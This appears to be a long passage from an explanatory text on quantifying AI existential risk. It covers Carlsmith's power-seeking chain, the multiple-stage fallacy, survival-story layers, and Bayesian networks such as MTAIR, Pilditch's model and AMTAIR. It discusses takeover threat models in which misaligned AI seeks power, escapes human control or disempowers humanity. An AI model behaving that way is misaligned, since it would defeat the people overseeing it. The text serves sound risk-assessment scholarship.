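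Multiplying the reviewers' six medians gives about 9%, but the median of their overall probabilities is only about 3%. The two figures differ because several reviewers gave a very low probability to one step, and that step varied between reviewers. An anonymous software engineer gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to feasibility, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, but only 10% to high-impact failure, for an overall probability of 2%. Wallace also reached 2%, mainly because he gave feasibility 10%. Such low answers sharply reduce a reviewer's own product, but how low they are doesn't affect the median for each step.

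Thorstad gave the lowest overall figure, with 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. His later paper argues that this kind of reasoning needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with almost any goal have reason to seek power. He finds that none of the leading defences establishes this strong version. This is a good reason not to be confident that AI systems will seek power but, as with Belrose and Pope's estimate for scheming, it can't by itself justify a figure as low as 0.1%.

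Soares gave the highest figure, 77%, which is the product of 85% for feasibility, 95% for alignment difficulty given feasibility, and 95% for catastrophe given both. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low". He expects governments and companies to respond so badly that humanity could fail even if alignment is not especially hard.

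Some reviewers also disliked the decomposition. Soares and Kokotajlo worried that a long chain of premises pushes the final probability down. Lifland thought Carlsmith should have asked what lasting safety would require instead of what a catastrophe would require, and the software engineer wanted a simpler argument. But most of the disagreement is about the premises. Kokotajlo's own six answers multiply to 44%, more than eight times Carlsmith's result. His overall estimate was 65%, so his doubts about the method account for the smaller part of his difference from Carlsmith.

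The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Their first four medians multiply to about 10%, compared with his 13.5%, so they roughly agreed with him about the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI. But their estimates imply only a 2% chance that such a disaster would become an existential catastrophe, while his imply 38%.

Part of this gap is about values, since the last premise is a judgment about how bad it would be for humans to lose power. Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, gave that premise 50% because he thought the AI systems' values might be only subtly wrong, or even better than ours. If a permanent loss of human control counts as an existential catastrophe by definition, the last premise is certain, and the superforecasters' product rises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

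### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage and concluded that he had about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. When Yudkowsky wrote his criticism, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's estimates for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets implied 74%.

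Yudkowsky suspects that Silver estimated the later stages by picturing the candidate he knew in 2015. Winning the early contests would have shown that Trump was stronger than Silver thought, so the later probabilities should have been higher. Ignoring that evidence would be the same mistake as giving heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss of the two-headed coin. Knowing about the mistake is not enough to avoid it, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

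In Carlsmith's chain, this problem is most serious at the disempowerment step. To estimate its probability properly, a person has to imagine that AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage and that earlier warnings weren't enough to prevent it. That should lower her opinion of the institutions that would have to stop the AI systems. If she pictures today's institutions facing their first serious problem, her estimate will be too low.

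People also treat every step as necessary when there are other ways to reach the outcome. Carlsmith acknowledges that his product is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or someone might deploy one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios like these.

The third error is to move every probability towards the middle. Suppose the right probability for some claim is 90%. If someone splits the claim into 20 steps, the steps need to average about 99.5% each. That sounds overconfident, so a careful person might give each step 95% and get a product of 36%. Anyone who wants a claim to look unlikely can therefore add more steps. Caution can also make a product too high. If the right probability for one step is 1% and a person raises it to 10%, the product becomes ten times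 too large.

Yudkowsky's worst example was programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had considered other routes to revival but found them much less likely. He conceded that an early version had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, but said he had since corrected this. He also pointed out that companies successfully use the same method to predict how many people who see an advert will buy something.

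Companies can measure how many people complete each step, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes, so their success with decomposition doesn't tell us much about Carlsmith's numbers. But forecasters also decompose events that lack such data. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

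Another commenter explained why Kaufman might still have made the first error. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance of a person being frozen well and staying frozen. If that happened, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make revival more likely. Kaufman had about 30 probabilities, and it would be very hard to adjust each one for everything the earlier successes implied.

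Carlsmith discusses all three errors in his report, and replies that an argument with few premises has its own danger, because it can hide how many things have to happen. He also argues that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. This seems right, since someone who estimates the risk directly still has to consider whether people would build the systems and whether anyone could stop them, but her answer doesn't show how she judged either.

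### What has to go wrong and what has to go right

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive, because all six conditions must hold for the catastrophe to occur. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough. Soares's model is disjunctive, since he thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

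Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He argues that a leading AI organisation will need a workable plan for using AGI to protect the world and enough time to carry it out. Its researchers will have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and its managers will have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure while preventing the technology from leaking.

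A list like this can produce the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. If survival has ten requirements, and each has an 80% chance of being met given that the earlier ones are, the chance of survival is about 11%. Anyone who moves high probabilities towards 50% will underestimate the chance of survival, just as Silver underestimated Trump's chance of nomination.

Soares anticipates this objection and agrees that his requirements are correlated, so survival is more likely than the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose three requirements each have a 30% chance of being met. The chance of meeting all three is 2.7% if they are independent, but 30% if a single factor, such as how competent people are at dealing with AI, decides them all. Soares thinks that competence will probably be low, and cites the American government's early response to COVID-19 as evidence. His high estimate therefore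 depends more on this judgement than on the number of requirements.

A commenter under Soares's essay pointed out that the model also makes the unstated assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, defended this assumption by arguing that human intelligence is far from the limit of what is possible. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which overtook 2,500 years of human knowledge of the board game Go after about three days of playing against itself. This argument may justify giving the assumption a high probability, but the model still needs to include that probability, because taking control of the world requires more than skill at a game.

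Soares also assumes that people will have to solve the alignment problem under some time pressure. His list therefore largely gives reasons to assign high probabilities to alignment difficulty and the later steps in Carlsmith's chain. The two approaches differ more in how omitted possibilities affect the result. Carlsmith's product can understate the risk because it leaves out any unlisted route to catastrophe, while a product of requirements for survival can overstate the risk because it leaves out any unlisted way of surviving.

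Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start with the ways humanity could survive. They identify four main ones and raise a difficulty for each:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. But AI has improved quickly, and companies are putting a lot of money and talent into improving it further.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. But everyone would have to agree, although each country or company could gain by continuing.
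- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity. But they may compete with us for resources, and may object to our plans to control them.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But more powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and there are limits to how reliable safeguards can be.

They treat these as layers of protection, where humanity survives if at least one layer works. To avoid counting the same survival twice, they estimate each layer's chance of working on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. The probability of destruction is then the product of the four failure probabilities. For example, if each layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%.

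*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes the approach as a reversal of the usual debate, because it means first assuming that powerful AI will destroy us and then asking what could save us. This may reveal assumptions that optimists had not examined. But the calculation has the same form as Carlsmith's, because several things have to go wrong before humanity is destroyed.

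Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these stories to rule out any significant risk. The confidence needed depends on what counts as significant. Each of the four layers must work with a probability of about 68% to get the risk below 1%, and about 82% to get it below 0.1%. These numbers don't seem absurd in themselves, but each layer has to be that reliable in worlds where the earlier ones have already failed. Cappelen and colleagues are also considering a period of a few thousand years. In their replies to critics, they argue that over such a long period even nation-states pose serious risks of causing an extinction-level catastrophe. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with estimates for 2070.

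### Adding routes without double counting

Even a perfect estimate of Carlsmith's six premises would cover only one kind of catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economic and political systems until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. This doesn't require any AI system to seek power. To combine two routes, we add their probabilities and subtract the overlap:

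P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

A catastrophe can happen only once, so we call a world vulnerable to a route if that route would cause catastrophe unless another caused it first. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 worlds are vulnerable to AI takeover and 40 to gradual collapse. Weak institutions would make both more likely, so many worlds could be vulnerable to both. If 25 are, the total is 50 + 40 − 25 = 65 worlds, or 6.5%. Adding the two routes would give 9%, because it counts those 25 worlds twice.

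The overlap also reduces the benefit of blocking one route. Preventing every AI takeover in this example would save 25 worlds, not 50, because gradual collapse would still ruin the other 25. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that anyone making claims about overall risk must first examine alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities.

We can avoid the subtraction by estimating the risk from the second route only in worlds where the first doesn't occur. In the example, gradual collapse happens in 15 of the 950 worlds without a takeover, so the total is again 50 + 15 = 65. In his review, Lifland put the risk from power-seeking AI at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35–40%. The difference of 5 to 10 percentage points covers worlds where only some other route leads to catastrophe.

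Another solution is to define categories that can't overlap. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) divide events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans into five categories. One is for unintended killing, and the other four are for killing intended by a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. Intended and unintended killing don't overlap, but a state and its AI system could both intend to kill, so an assessor would need a rule for assigning shared cases before adding the probabilities. The categories also leave out catastrophes in which most people survive.

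### Checking the result

The simplest check is to estimate the conclusion directly before multiplying the probabilities, then compare that estimate with the product. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters to do this. A large difference, like the one between Kokotajlo's 44% and 65%, is a reason to re-examine the conditions and look for missing routes to the conclusion, though it doesn't show which number is wrong.

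An assessor can also estimate the complement, the probability that the event won't happen. Someone who gives disempowerment a 40% chance after a trillion-dollar disaster should give a 60% chance that it doesn't follow. If she considers a week later how people might regain control and gives an 80% chance that it doesn't follow, at least one of her answers is wrong. Carlsmith rewrote his argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe and got a probability of about 95%, which matches his original 5% for catastrophe. But he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the match is only weak evidence that the wording didn't affect him.

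The intermediate products are worth checking too. Carlsmith's first four probabilities multiply to a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI will do over $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Someone who finds that figure far too high or too low has a reason to change one of the four, even if the final 5% seemed about right.

Finally, an assessor can try a shorter chain. Carlsmith's appendix has a version with three premises, to which he gives 65%, 35% and 20%, for a product of 4.6%. This version drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the original and some others, and its probability should be at least the original 5.1%. The shortfall is small enough to be rounding, but a larger one would have revealed a mistake. Soares also used three steps and got 77%, so the number of steps can't explain why he and Carlsmith disagree.

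## Building a Bayesian network from an argument

A chain of conditional probabilities is hard to fill in when several steps depend on the same factor. If alignment is hard, AI systems are more likely to end up with the wrong goals, and developers are less likely to correct them. Someone estimating the chance of correction given wrong goals therefore has to take into account that wrong goals are evidence that alignment is hard.

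In a Bayesian network, she writes such dependencies down. Each variable is a node in a diagram, and an arrow runs from a variable, called the parent, to another that it directly influences. The arrows can't form a loop. A node without parents needs only a prior. Every other node needs a conditional probability table, which gives its probability for each combination of its parents' values. The probability of any complete outcome is then the product of one entry from each table:

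P(all the variables) = the product of P(each variable | its parents)

This is the chain rule, simplified so that each probability depends only on the variable's parents instead of on every earlier variable. When we leave out an arrow, we therefore assume that once we know a variable's parents, learning the values of the other earlier variables wouldn't change its probability.

### A worked example

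Suppose an essay argues that alignment may be hard, that if it is, AI systems will probably be misaligned, and that developers would then probably fail to correct them.

We start by listing the claims, wording each one so that it is true or false in every possible world. "Developers fail to correct the misaligned system" has no clear meaning if no system is misaligned, so we change it to "developers would fail to correct a misaligned system if they had one". Next we draw arrows for the dependencies, from "alignment is hard" to both "the system is misaligned" and "developers would fail to correct it". Then we fill in the probability tables with illustrative numbers.

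| Claim | If alignment is hard | If alignment is not hard |
|---|---|---|
| The system is misaligned | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Developers would fail to correct it | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The prior for "alignment is hard" is 0.5, so alignment is hard in 500 out of 1,000 imaginary worlds. The system is misaligned in 400 of these, and developers fail to correct it in 240. In the other 500 worlds, the system is misaligned in 100, and developers fail to correct it in 10. Developers therefore fail to correct a misaligned system in 250 of the 1,000 worlds, or 25%.

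Ignoring the shared cause would give a lower answer. The overall probabilities of misalignment and of failing to correct it are 50% and 35%, which multiply to 17.5%. But alignment is hard in 400 of the 500 worlds with a misaligned system, so the chance of failure across those 500 worlds is 50%, not 35%. A person using the chain rule could also reach 25%, but she would have to estimate that 50% directly. With the network, she can calculate it from estimates that are easier to think about.

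The last step is to test how sensitive the answer is to each input. Raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the answer from 25% to 34%. Adding 0.2 to either estimate for the hard worlds raises the answer to 31% or 33%, but the same change to either estimate for the other worlds raises it only to 26% or 27%. The prior and the estimates for the hard worlds affect the answer most, so refining them is the best use of limited time.

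We can also calculate against the direction of the arrows. If we learn that the system is misaligned, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 80%.

### The MTAIR model

The Modelling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's report into an interactive model that runs in a web browser. The model has about 150 objects arranged as an influence diagram, which is similar to a Bayesian network but can also contain decisions and calculated quantities.

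The core of the model is a chain of Carlsmith's six premises, each with a slider for its probability. As users move the sliders, the model shows the probability that each premise and all the earlier ones are true. Users can choose a deadline other than 2070, but this doesn't change the calculation, so they have to adjust their estimates themselves. They can also load the answers of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, one at a time or as a median. Other controls let them give weight to outside-view arguments and replace single probabilities with distributions.

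For one person's six probabilities, the core of the model gives the same answer as multiplying them together. The model is more useful for comparing different people's estimates. A user who disagrees with a reviewer can copy the reviewer's answers into her own sliders one by one and see which premise accounts for most of the difference. But the six premises have no shared parent, such as the competence of governments, so she has to allow for common causes herself.

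### Pilditch's network

Toby Pilditch, who specialises in modelling complex inference problems and says he is not an expert on AI, built a network with more structure. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* describes its 11 yes-or-no variables, which he organised like a murder case. To cause an existential catastrophe, a misaligned AGI needs a motive (its goals), an opportunity (the ability to get around human control) and the means (enough power). Since AGI doesn't exist yet, the network also includes people's incentive to build and deploy it.

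Five of the variables have no parents. The table shows the priors he gave them for 2070.

| Variable | Prior |
|---|---|
| AGI is feasible and affordable to build | 65% |
| A viable design exists | 65% |
| Users can't recognise the AGI's dangerous features | 50% |
| Users don't understand the system they put it in well enough to spot misuse | 40% |
| That system gives an AGI enough levers to cause a catastrophe | 20% |

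If a viable design exists, Pilditch gives the AGI an 80% chance of having misaligned goals when users understand their own system poorly and 60% when they understand it well, and uses the same two numbers for its chance of escaping control. The chance that people want the AGI is 80% if they can't see its dangerous features, but 1% if they can see that it is both misaligned and uncontrollable. Once an AGI exists with motive, means and opportunity, the chance of catastrophe is 95% if people have an incentive to deploy it and 10% if they don't.

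Pilditch ran the network separately for each year, with the priors changing steadily over time, and drew 10,000 sets of inputs per year from distributions around his estimates. The average probability of catastrophe was 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. Assuming someone has built AGI, the average for 2070 was 5.3%.

He argues that people who multiply a simple chain of probabilities risk being overconfident. In his example, if AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible, and people would build a feasible AGI 80% of the time, the chance that they build it is 24%. He then adds incentive as another parent. There is a 60% chance that people have an incentive, and they build a feasible AGI 90% of the time with one and 5% of the time without. The answer falls to about 17% because the new estimates imply that people build a feasible AGI 56% of the time, not 80%. A simple chain using 56% would give the same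 answer. Adding the parent is still useful if it makes someone notice that 80% was too high.

The numbers also matter a great deal in his full network. Calculating directly from his central estimates for 2070 gives about 1.6%, close to the simulation's average. This figure would fall to 0.2% if users could always recognise an AGI's dangerous features, and rise to 2.9% if they never could. The low result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that people would rarely want an AGI they knew to be dangerous. Someone who expects competition to override such fears would get a higher figure from the same diagram.

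Leaving out an arrow can also change the result. Pilditch draws no arrow between affordability and a viable design, which treats them as independent, so the chance of having both is 65% × 65%, or 42%. But Carlsmith, whose report Pilditch cites for the design, gave a 65% chance that such systems would become both possible and affordable, which seems to cover the two together. Using 65% for the pair raises the result from 1.6% to about 2.4%.

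### Extracting networks with language models

Building a network by hand can take days or weeks. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis (Meyer, 2025), presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to automate most of the process.

The system has two main stages. First, a language model reads a text and lists its claims, indenting each cause under its effect. The software then turns this list into questions, one for each entry needed in the network's probability tables, and a language model answers them from the text. For example, a test passage about a lawn said that people "usually don't run the sprinkler" when it rains, and the model put the probability of the sprinkler running in the rain at about 1%. Because the stages are separate, a person can correct the network's structure before any probabilities are added.

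Most authors don't give every probability that a network requires. The software fills the gaps using the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the most spread-out probabilities that fit what is known. If nothing is known about a yes-or-no claim, it gets 50%. *AMTAIR*, the thesis chapter on the system's design, describes such estimates as conservative, but 50% is not conservative for a claim such as "AI systems take control". This is the principle of indifference again, so the answer will depend on how the language model happened to divide up the claims.

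Getting the structure right took many attempts. When Meyer simply asked a language model to extract an argument's structure, it returned anything from flowcharts to philosophical musings. Given more detailed instructions, it invented claims to complete the argument and confused causes with reasons, which can reverse an arrow in the network. For example, smoke is a reason to believe there is a fire, even though the fire causes the smoke.

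To judge the results, Meyer asked two people, Johannes and Jelena Meyer, to extract networks by hand from Carlsmith's report and from a paper on near-term AI by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. They agreed on about 85% of the main causal relationships, but their probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.6 and sometimes differed by 30 percentage points. The thesis reports these results for the software:

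- For well-structured arguments, its F1 score for structure was about 0.75 to 0.80. This score combines the share of the correct items that the software found with the share of its own items that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.
- Its performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts than on academic papers.
- Its probabilities were within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases.
- It was 50 to 100 times faster than a person. It processed the near-term AI paper in under two minutes, while each human took four to six hours.

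These figures are preliminary, and *AMTAIR* states that comprehensive validation "remains future work". Meyer proposed testing the system on contradictory, circular and deceptive arguments but reports no results from such tests. The known failures mostly involve unstated assumptions, nested conditions and vague words such as "significant", which might mean 10% in one text and 60% in another.

Software with an error of 0.15 on every premise could give a probability for Carlsmith's conclusion that is several times too high or too low, because his six probabilities are multiplied together. Adding 0.15 to each, with a maximum of 1, raises his 5% to 18%, and subtracting 0.15 from each lowers it to 0.8%. For now the software's structural output seems more useful than its probabilities, since a person can check a list of claims against the text much faster than they can write one.

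Some disagreements about structure have no correct answer. Meyer's example is a short passage saying that advanced AI will probably seek self-preservation and resources, and that this could be catastrophic without careful alignment. One reader might draw a single chain from advanced AI through unaligned goals to catastrophe, while another might draw self-preservation, resource acquisition and failed alignment as three separate causes. Both diagrams are reasonable, but they need different tables and could give different probabilities.

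### Networks for current AI risks

Researchers have also begun to use these methods for risks from existing AI systems, where tests can supply some of the information. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating expert judgement as a prior and updating it on the results of model evaluations.

Suppose experts building a small network think there is a 30% chance that a new model can give real help with a certain kind of cyberattack. An attack succeeds 40% of the time with that help and 10% without it, so the overall chance of success is 19%. A model that can help passes a laboratory test 90% of the time, and one that can't passes 20% of the time. If the new model passes, the probability that it can help rises from 30% to 66%, and the chance that an attack succeeds rises from 19% to 30%. Passing the test is evidence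 about attacks, though not a cause of their success, because both the test result and the attack's success depend on what the model can do.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a fuller procedure, developed at the organisation SaferAI:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
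3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI adds, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a distribution of yearly harm.

The result is a claim such as "there is an X% chance of more than $Y in annual cyber damages", which a company or regulator can compare with a limit set in advance. Companies' existing safety frameworks mostly set limits on what a model can do, but how dangerous a capability is depends on who uses it and against whom.

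A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), represents such models as Bayesian networks. In its ransomware model, users enter a system's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and the network gives a distribution for each part of the attack. Users who are unsure what a system can do can enter a range of scores. They can also estimate yearly losses if attackers had an AI that reached the top of every benchmark. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set limits on acceptable risk. It describes their use in AI risk management as "underexplored" and says a robust network would probably need many variables.

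Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well, though they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks and don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time. Loss of control will be much harder to model. Records of cyberattacks from before AI provide a baseline, and if a model predicts a tenfold increase in losses that doesn't happen, its makers can look for the mistake. An existential catastrophe has no such baseline, and nobody could correct the model afterwards. Tests might improve the estimates for some early steps, such as whether an AI system can break into other computers, but the later steps would still depend on judgement.

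### Where networks break

With yes-or-no variables, each extra parent doubles the number of rows in a node's probability table. A node with five parents has 32 rows, and one with ten has 1,024, which is too many for an expert to estimate carefully. Pilditch kept his tables manageable by treating many combinations as impossible, and 30 of the 32 rows for his final variable are zero. This is safe when a combination is impossible by definition, but it can also rule out real possibilities. For example, his network gives an AGI no chance of gaining enough power unless the system it is put in already offers the necessary levers, which excludes an AGI that creates its own.

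Having to fill in every row also tempts people to invent numbers. Pilditch colour-coded his table entries to show which came from logic, which from earlier analyses and which were placeholders that experts had not yet studied. This is a good habit, but someone who sees only the final 1.68% can't tell which entries were placeholders. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones.

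Missing variables are harder to notice. If we had left "alignment is hard" out of the worked example and treated the other two variables as independent, the calculation would have given 17.5% without any warning. Analysts who disagree about the structure can use Bayesian model averaging, in which they build several networks and average the results, weighting each by how well it fits the data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, cites this method. But we have hardly any data for choosing between models of existential catastrophe, and averaging can't add a variable that all the models lack.

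The ban on loops is another limitation. A minor AI disaster might lead to regulation, which would slow AI development and so change the chance of further disasters. To represent this, a modeller needs a separate copy of each variable for each period, with arrows running from one period to the next. Pilditch's network treats each year separately, so an event in one year can't affect the next. He suggested this extension as future work.

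Finally, people can give different answers because they understand a variable differently. Participants in a workshop on the MTAIR model had trouble with the premise that AI systems cause $1 trillion of damage on the way to taking over. In some of the takeovers they discussed, AI systems gained resources legally or used manipulation and economic pressure, and might never cause damage of that kind. Participants also asked whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion.

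They had a similar problem with "alignment is hard". They took it to mean that at least one dangerous system would exist, but this leaves open whether safe systems would exist too. One person might picture a careful company using safe AI to defend against a reckless competitor's system, while another pictures a world where every advanced system is misaligned. These two people could give very different probabilities for the next premise while agreeing about what would happen in each world. Several participants suggested splitting the premise in two, to ask separately whether anyone builds misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones. This would make the questions clearer, but any later variable that depended on both answers would need a table twice as long.

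## Judging how much an argument should count

A chain of premises or a network gives a probability assuming the argument behind it is correct. A reader still has to decide how much that argument should change her view. This is harder if she has heard several arguments and suspects that any of them could contain a mistake nobody has noticed.

Logic is not much help in judging how much an argument should count. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is too strict, because hardly any everyday arguments are logically valid, and also too lenient. "AI is improving, therefore it will either rain tomorrow or not" is valid, but its premise has nothing to do with its conclusion. Diagrams of which claims support or attack which others have a similar problem. If someone denies that a book is in the library on the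 grounds that the moon is made of cheese, a diagram can record the objection but can't show that it is worthless.

The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, propose using Bayes' rule instead. They separate an argument's force, which is how much it should change a person's credence, from how convinced that person ends up. The likelihood ratio is one measure of force. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 would take the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study from 0.12% to 0.36%, and the median member of the concerned group from 20% to 43%. The two could agree about the argument's force and still have very different credences. If they also disagree about the likelihood ratio, their priors don't fully explain the difference in their credences.

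This approach explains what is wrong with circular arguments. "God exists, because God exists" is valid, but it has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Some arguments about AI are nearly circular. If "superintelligence" means a system that can beat humanity at anything, then a hostile superintelligence would win by definition. The open question is whether anyone will build such a system.

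An argument's likelihood ratio is harder to interpret when the argument contains no new facts. One option is to treat the argument's existence as the evidence. The ratio is then how much more likely people looking for a case for the claim were to find one this good if the claim is true than if it is false. Clever people have made good-looking cases for many false claims, so the ratio will rarely be enormous, and it is smaller if many motivated people have been searching for years.

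*Modeling the Ellsberg Paradox by Argument Strength* (2017) describes another way to measure strength, which assigns probabilities to the premises and works out the lowest and highest probabilities the conclusion could then have. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people will build AI systems with long-term goals, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. The premises don't cover the other 20% of cases, where the chance of catastrophe could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall probability lies between 40% and 60%. This range shows how much the premises leave open, but not how far the argument should move a particular listener, who may already believe all of it.

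Hahn and Oaksford also discuss critics who think probability is the wrong tool. Some of them prefer Theophrastus' rule, by which a chain of deductive arguments is never weaker than its weakest link. Under that rule, Carlsmith's six premises would support his conclusion to a degree of at least 40%, the lowest figure he gives any premise, instead of 5%. That seems wrong, because the other premises could fail too.

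Other critics say that nobody has the exact numbers the method needs. Hahn and Oaksford reply that people can use just a few values, such as 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and check whether more precision would matter. For existential catastrophe it would matter a great deal, because the lowest of those values is 10% and the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12%.

### Ignorance, experts and analogies

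"No AI has caused a catastrophe yet, so AI is safe" is an argument from ignorance, which textbooks traditionally list as a fallacy. Hahn and Oaksford argue that such arguments can be good or bad depending on their content. If proper tests find no toxic effects from a drug, we can reasonably conclude that it is not toxic, because the tests would probably have revealed such an effect. Concluding that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't is much less reasonable, since we have no good test for ghosts.

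How much the absence of an AI catastrophe so far should lower our credence in one this century depends on how likely it was to have happened by now if it is coming. For most of the time so far, no AI system has been remotely capable of causing one. Suppose there was a 98% chance of reaching the end of 2026 without a catastrophe if one is coming, and a 100% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98, and a credence of 5% falls to 4.9%. The absence of a catastrophe would be much stronger evidence against one if systems capable of taking over had already been running for twenty years. If the chance of getting through those years safely was only 30% in worlds where AI eventually causes a catastrophe, the same credence would fall to 1.6%.

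Some people who worry about AI argue that it must be dangerous because nobody has proved it safe. Suppose there was a 5% chance that someone would have found a proof by now if AI is safe, and no chance if it isn't. The lack of a proof then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, in favor of danger. This raises a 5% credence that AI is dangerous to 5.2%.

Appeals to experts are also traditionally considered fallacies, but they can be reasonable. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that such appeals are always weak. Makuła (2022), in *The Devil is in the Framework*, replies that Mizrahi's conclusion mostly results from how he classifies arguments, because he only counts cases where no other evidence supports the expert's opinion.

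*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two models of how far to trust a source. One is a simple model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source says "yes" with some fixed probability, whatever the truth is, for example by tossing a coin. The listener doesn't know which kind she is dealing with.

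Suppose someone gives a 5% probability to an AI catastrophe and a 50% probability to an expert being reliable. A reliable expert always predicts correctly, and an unreliable one flips a coin. The expert then says that the catastrophe will happen. In 2,000 imaginary worlds, the catastrophe is coming in 100. The expert is reliable in 50 of those and warns in all of them, and is unreliable in the other 50 and warns in 25. Of the 1,900 worlds with no catastrophe coming, the expert is unreliable in 950 and warns in 475. The expert therefore warns in 550 worlds, and the catastrophe is coming in 75 of them, or about 14%. The warning has a likelihood ratio of 3 because it is three times as likely when the catastrophe is coming (75%) as when it isn't (25%).

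The listener should also trust the expert less. The expert is reliable in only 50 of the 550 worlds with a warning, so her trust falls from 50% to 9%. A surprising claim lowers trust in its source, even when hearing it from that source makes the claim more likely. This may be why sceptics and worried people form such different opinions of the person who gave the same warning. If the listener had started at 50% on the catastrophe, her trust in the expert would not have changed. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the model on how people revise their trust in a source, and their results supported it.

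The listener also has to consider what an unreliable expert would have said. If unreliable experts give the warning 90% of the time, perhaps because alarm gets attention, its likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 2. If they give it only 10% of the time, perhaps because they would lose money or friends, the ratio rises to 11. In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) divided reliability into expertise and trustworthiness, and found that people's ratings of appeals to experts broadly matched a Bayesian network that included both. The head of an AI company might score high on expertise and low on trustworthiness.

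The rival model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, allows for sources that are wrong more often than right. A warning from such an expert is evidence of safety. Calling anyone that unreliable is a strong claim, and the common suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the dangers for publicity doesn't support it. If the companies would give the same warnings whether or not the dangers were real, the warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change our estimate of the risk.

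An analogy can support a conclusion about AI only through a general rule that covers both cases. For example, one popular analogy is that humans came to dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so AI systems with superior abilities could come to dominate humans. This argument needs a rule such as "whoever has a large advantage in ability usually ends up in control".

Suppose someone gives this rule a 30% probability, and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% if the rule is true and 2% if it is false, which makes 5% overall. She then considers the human case, which she thinks was 90% likely if the rule is true and 30% likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio for the rule is 3, and her credence in it rises from 30% to 56%. But her credence in a catastrophe rises only from 5% to 7.6%, because AI could be an exception even if the rule is true. If she based her prior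 on what happened to the mammoths, she shouldn't adjust at all, because she has already counted the human case.

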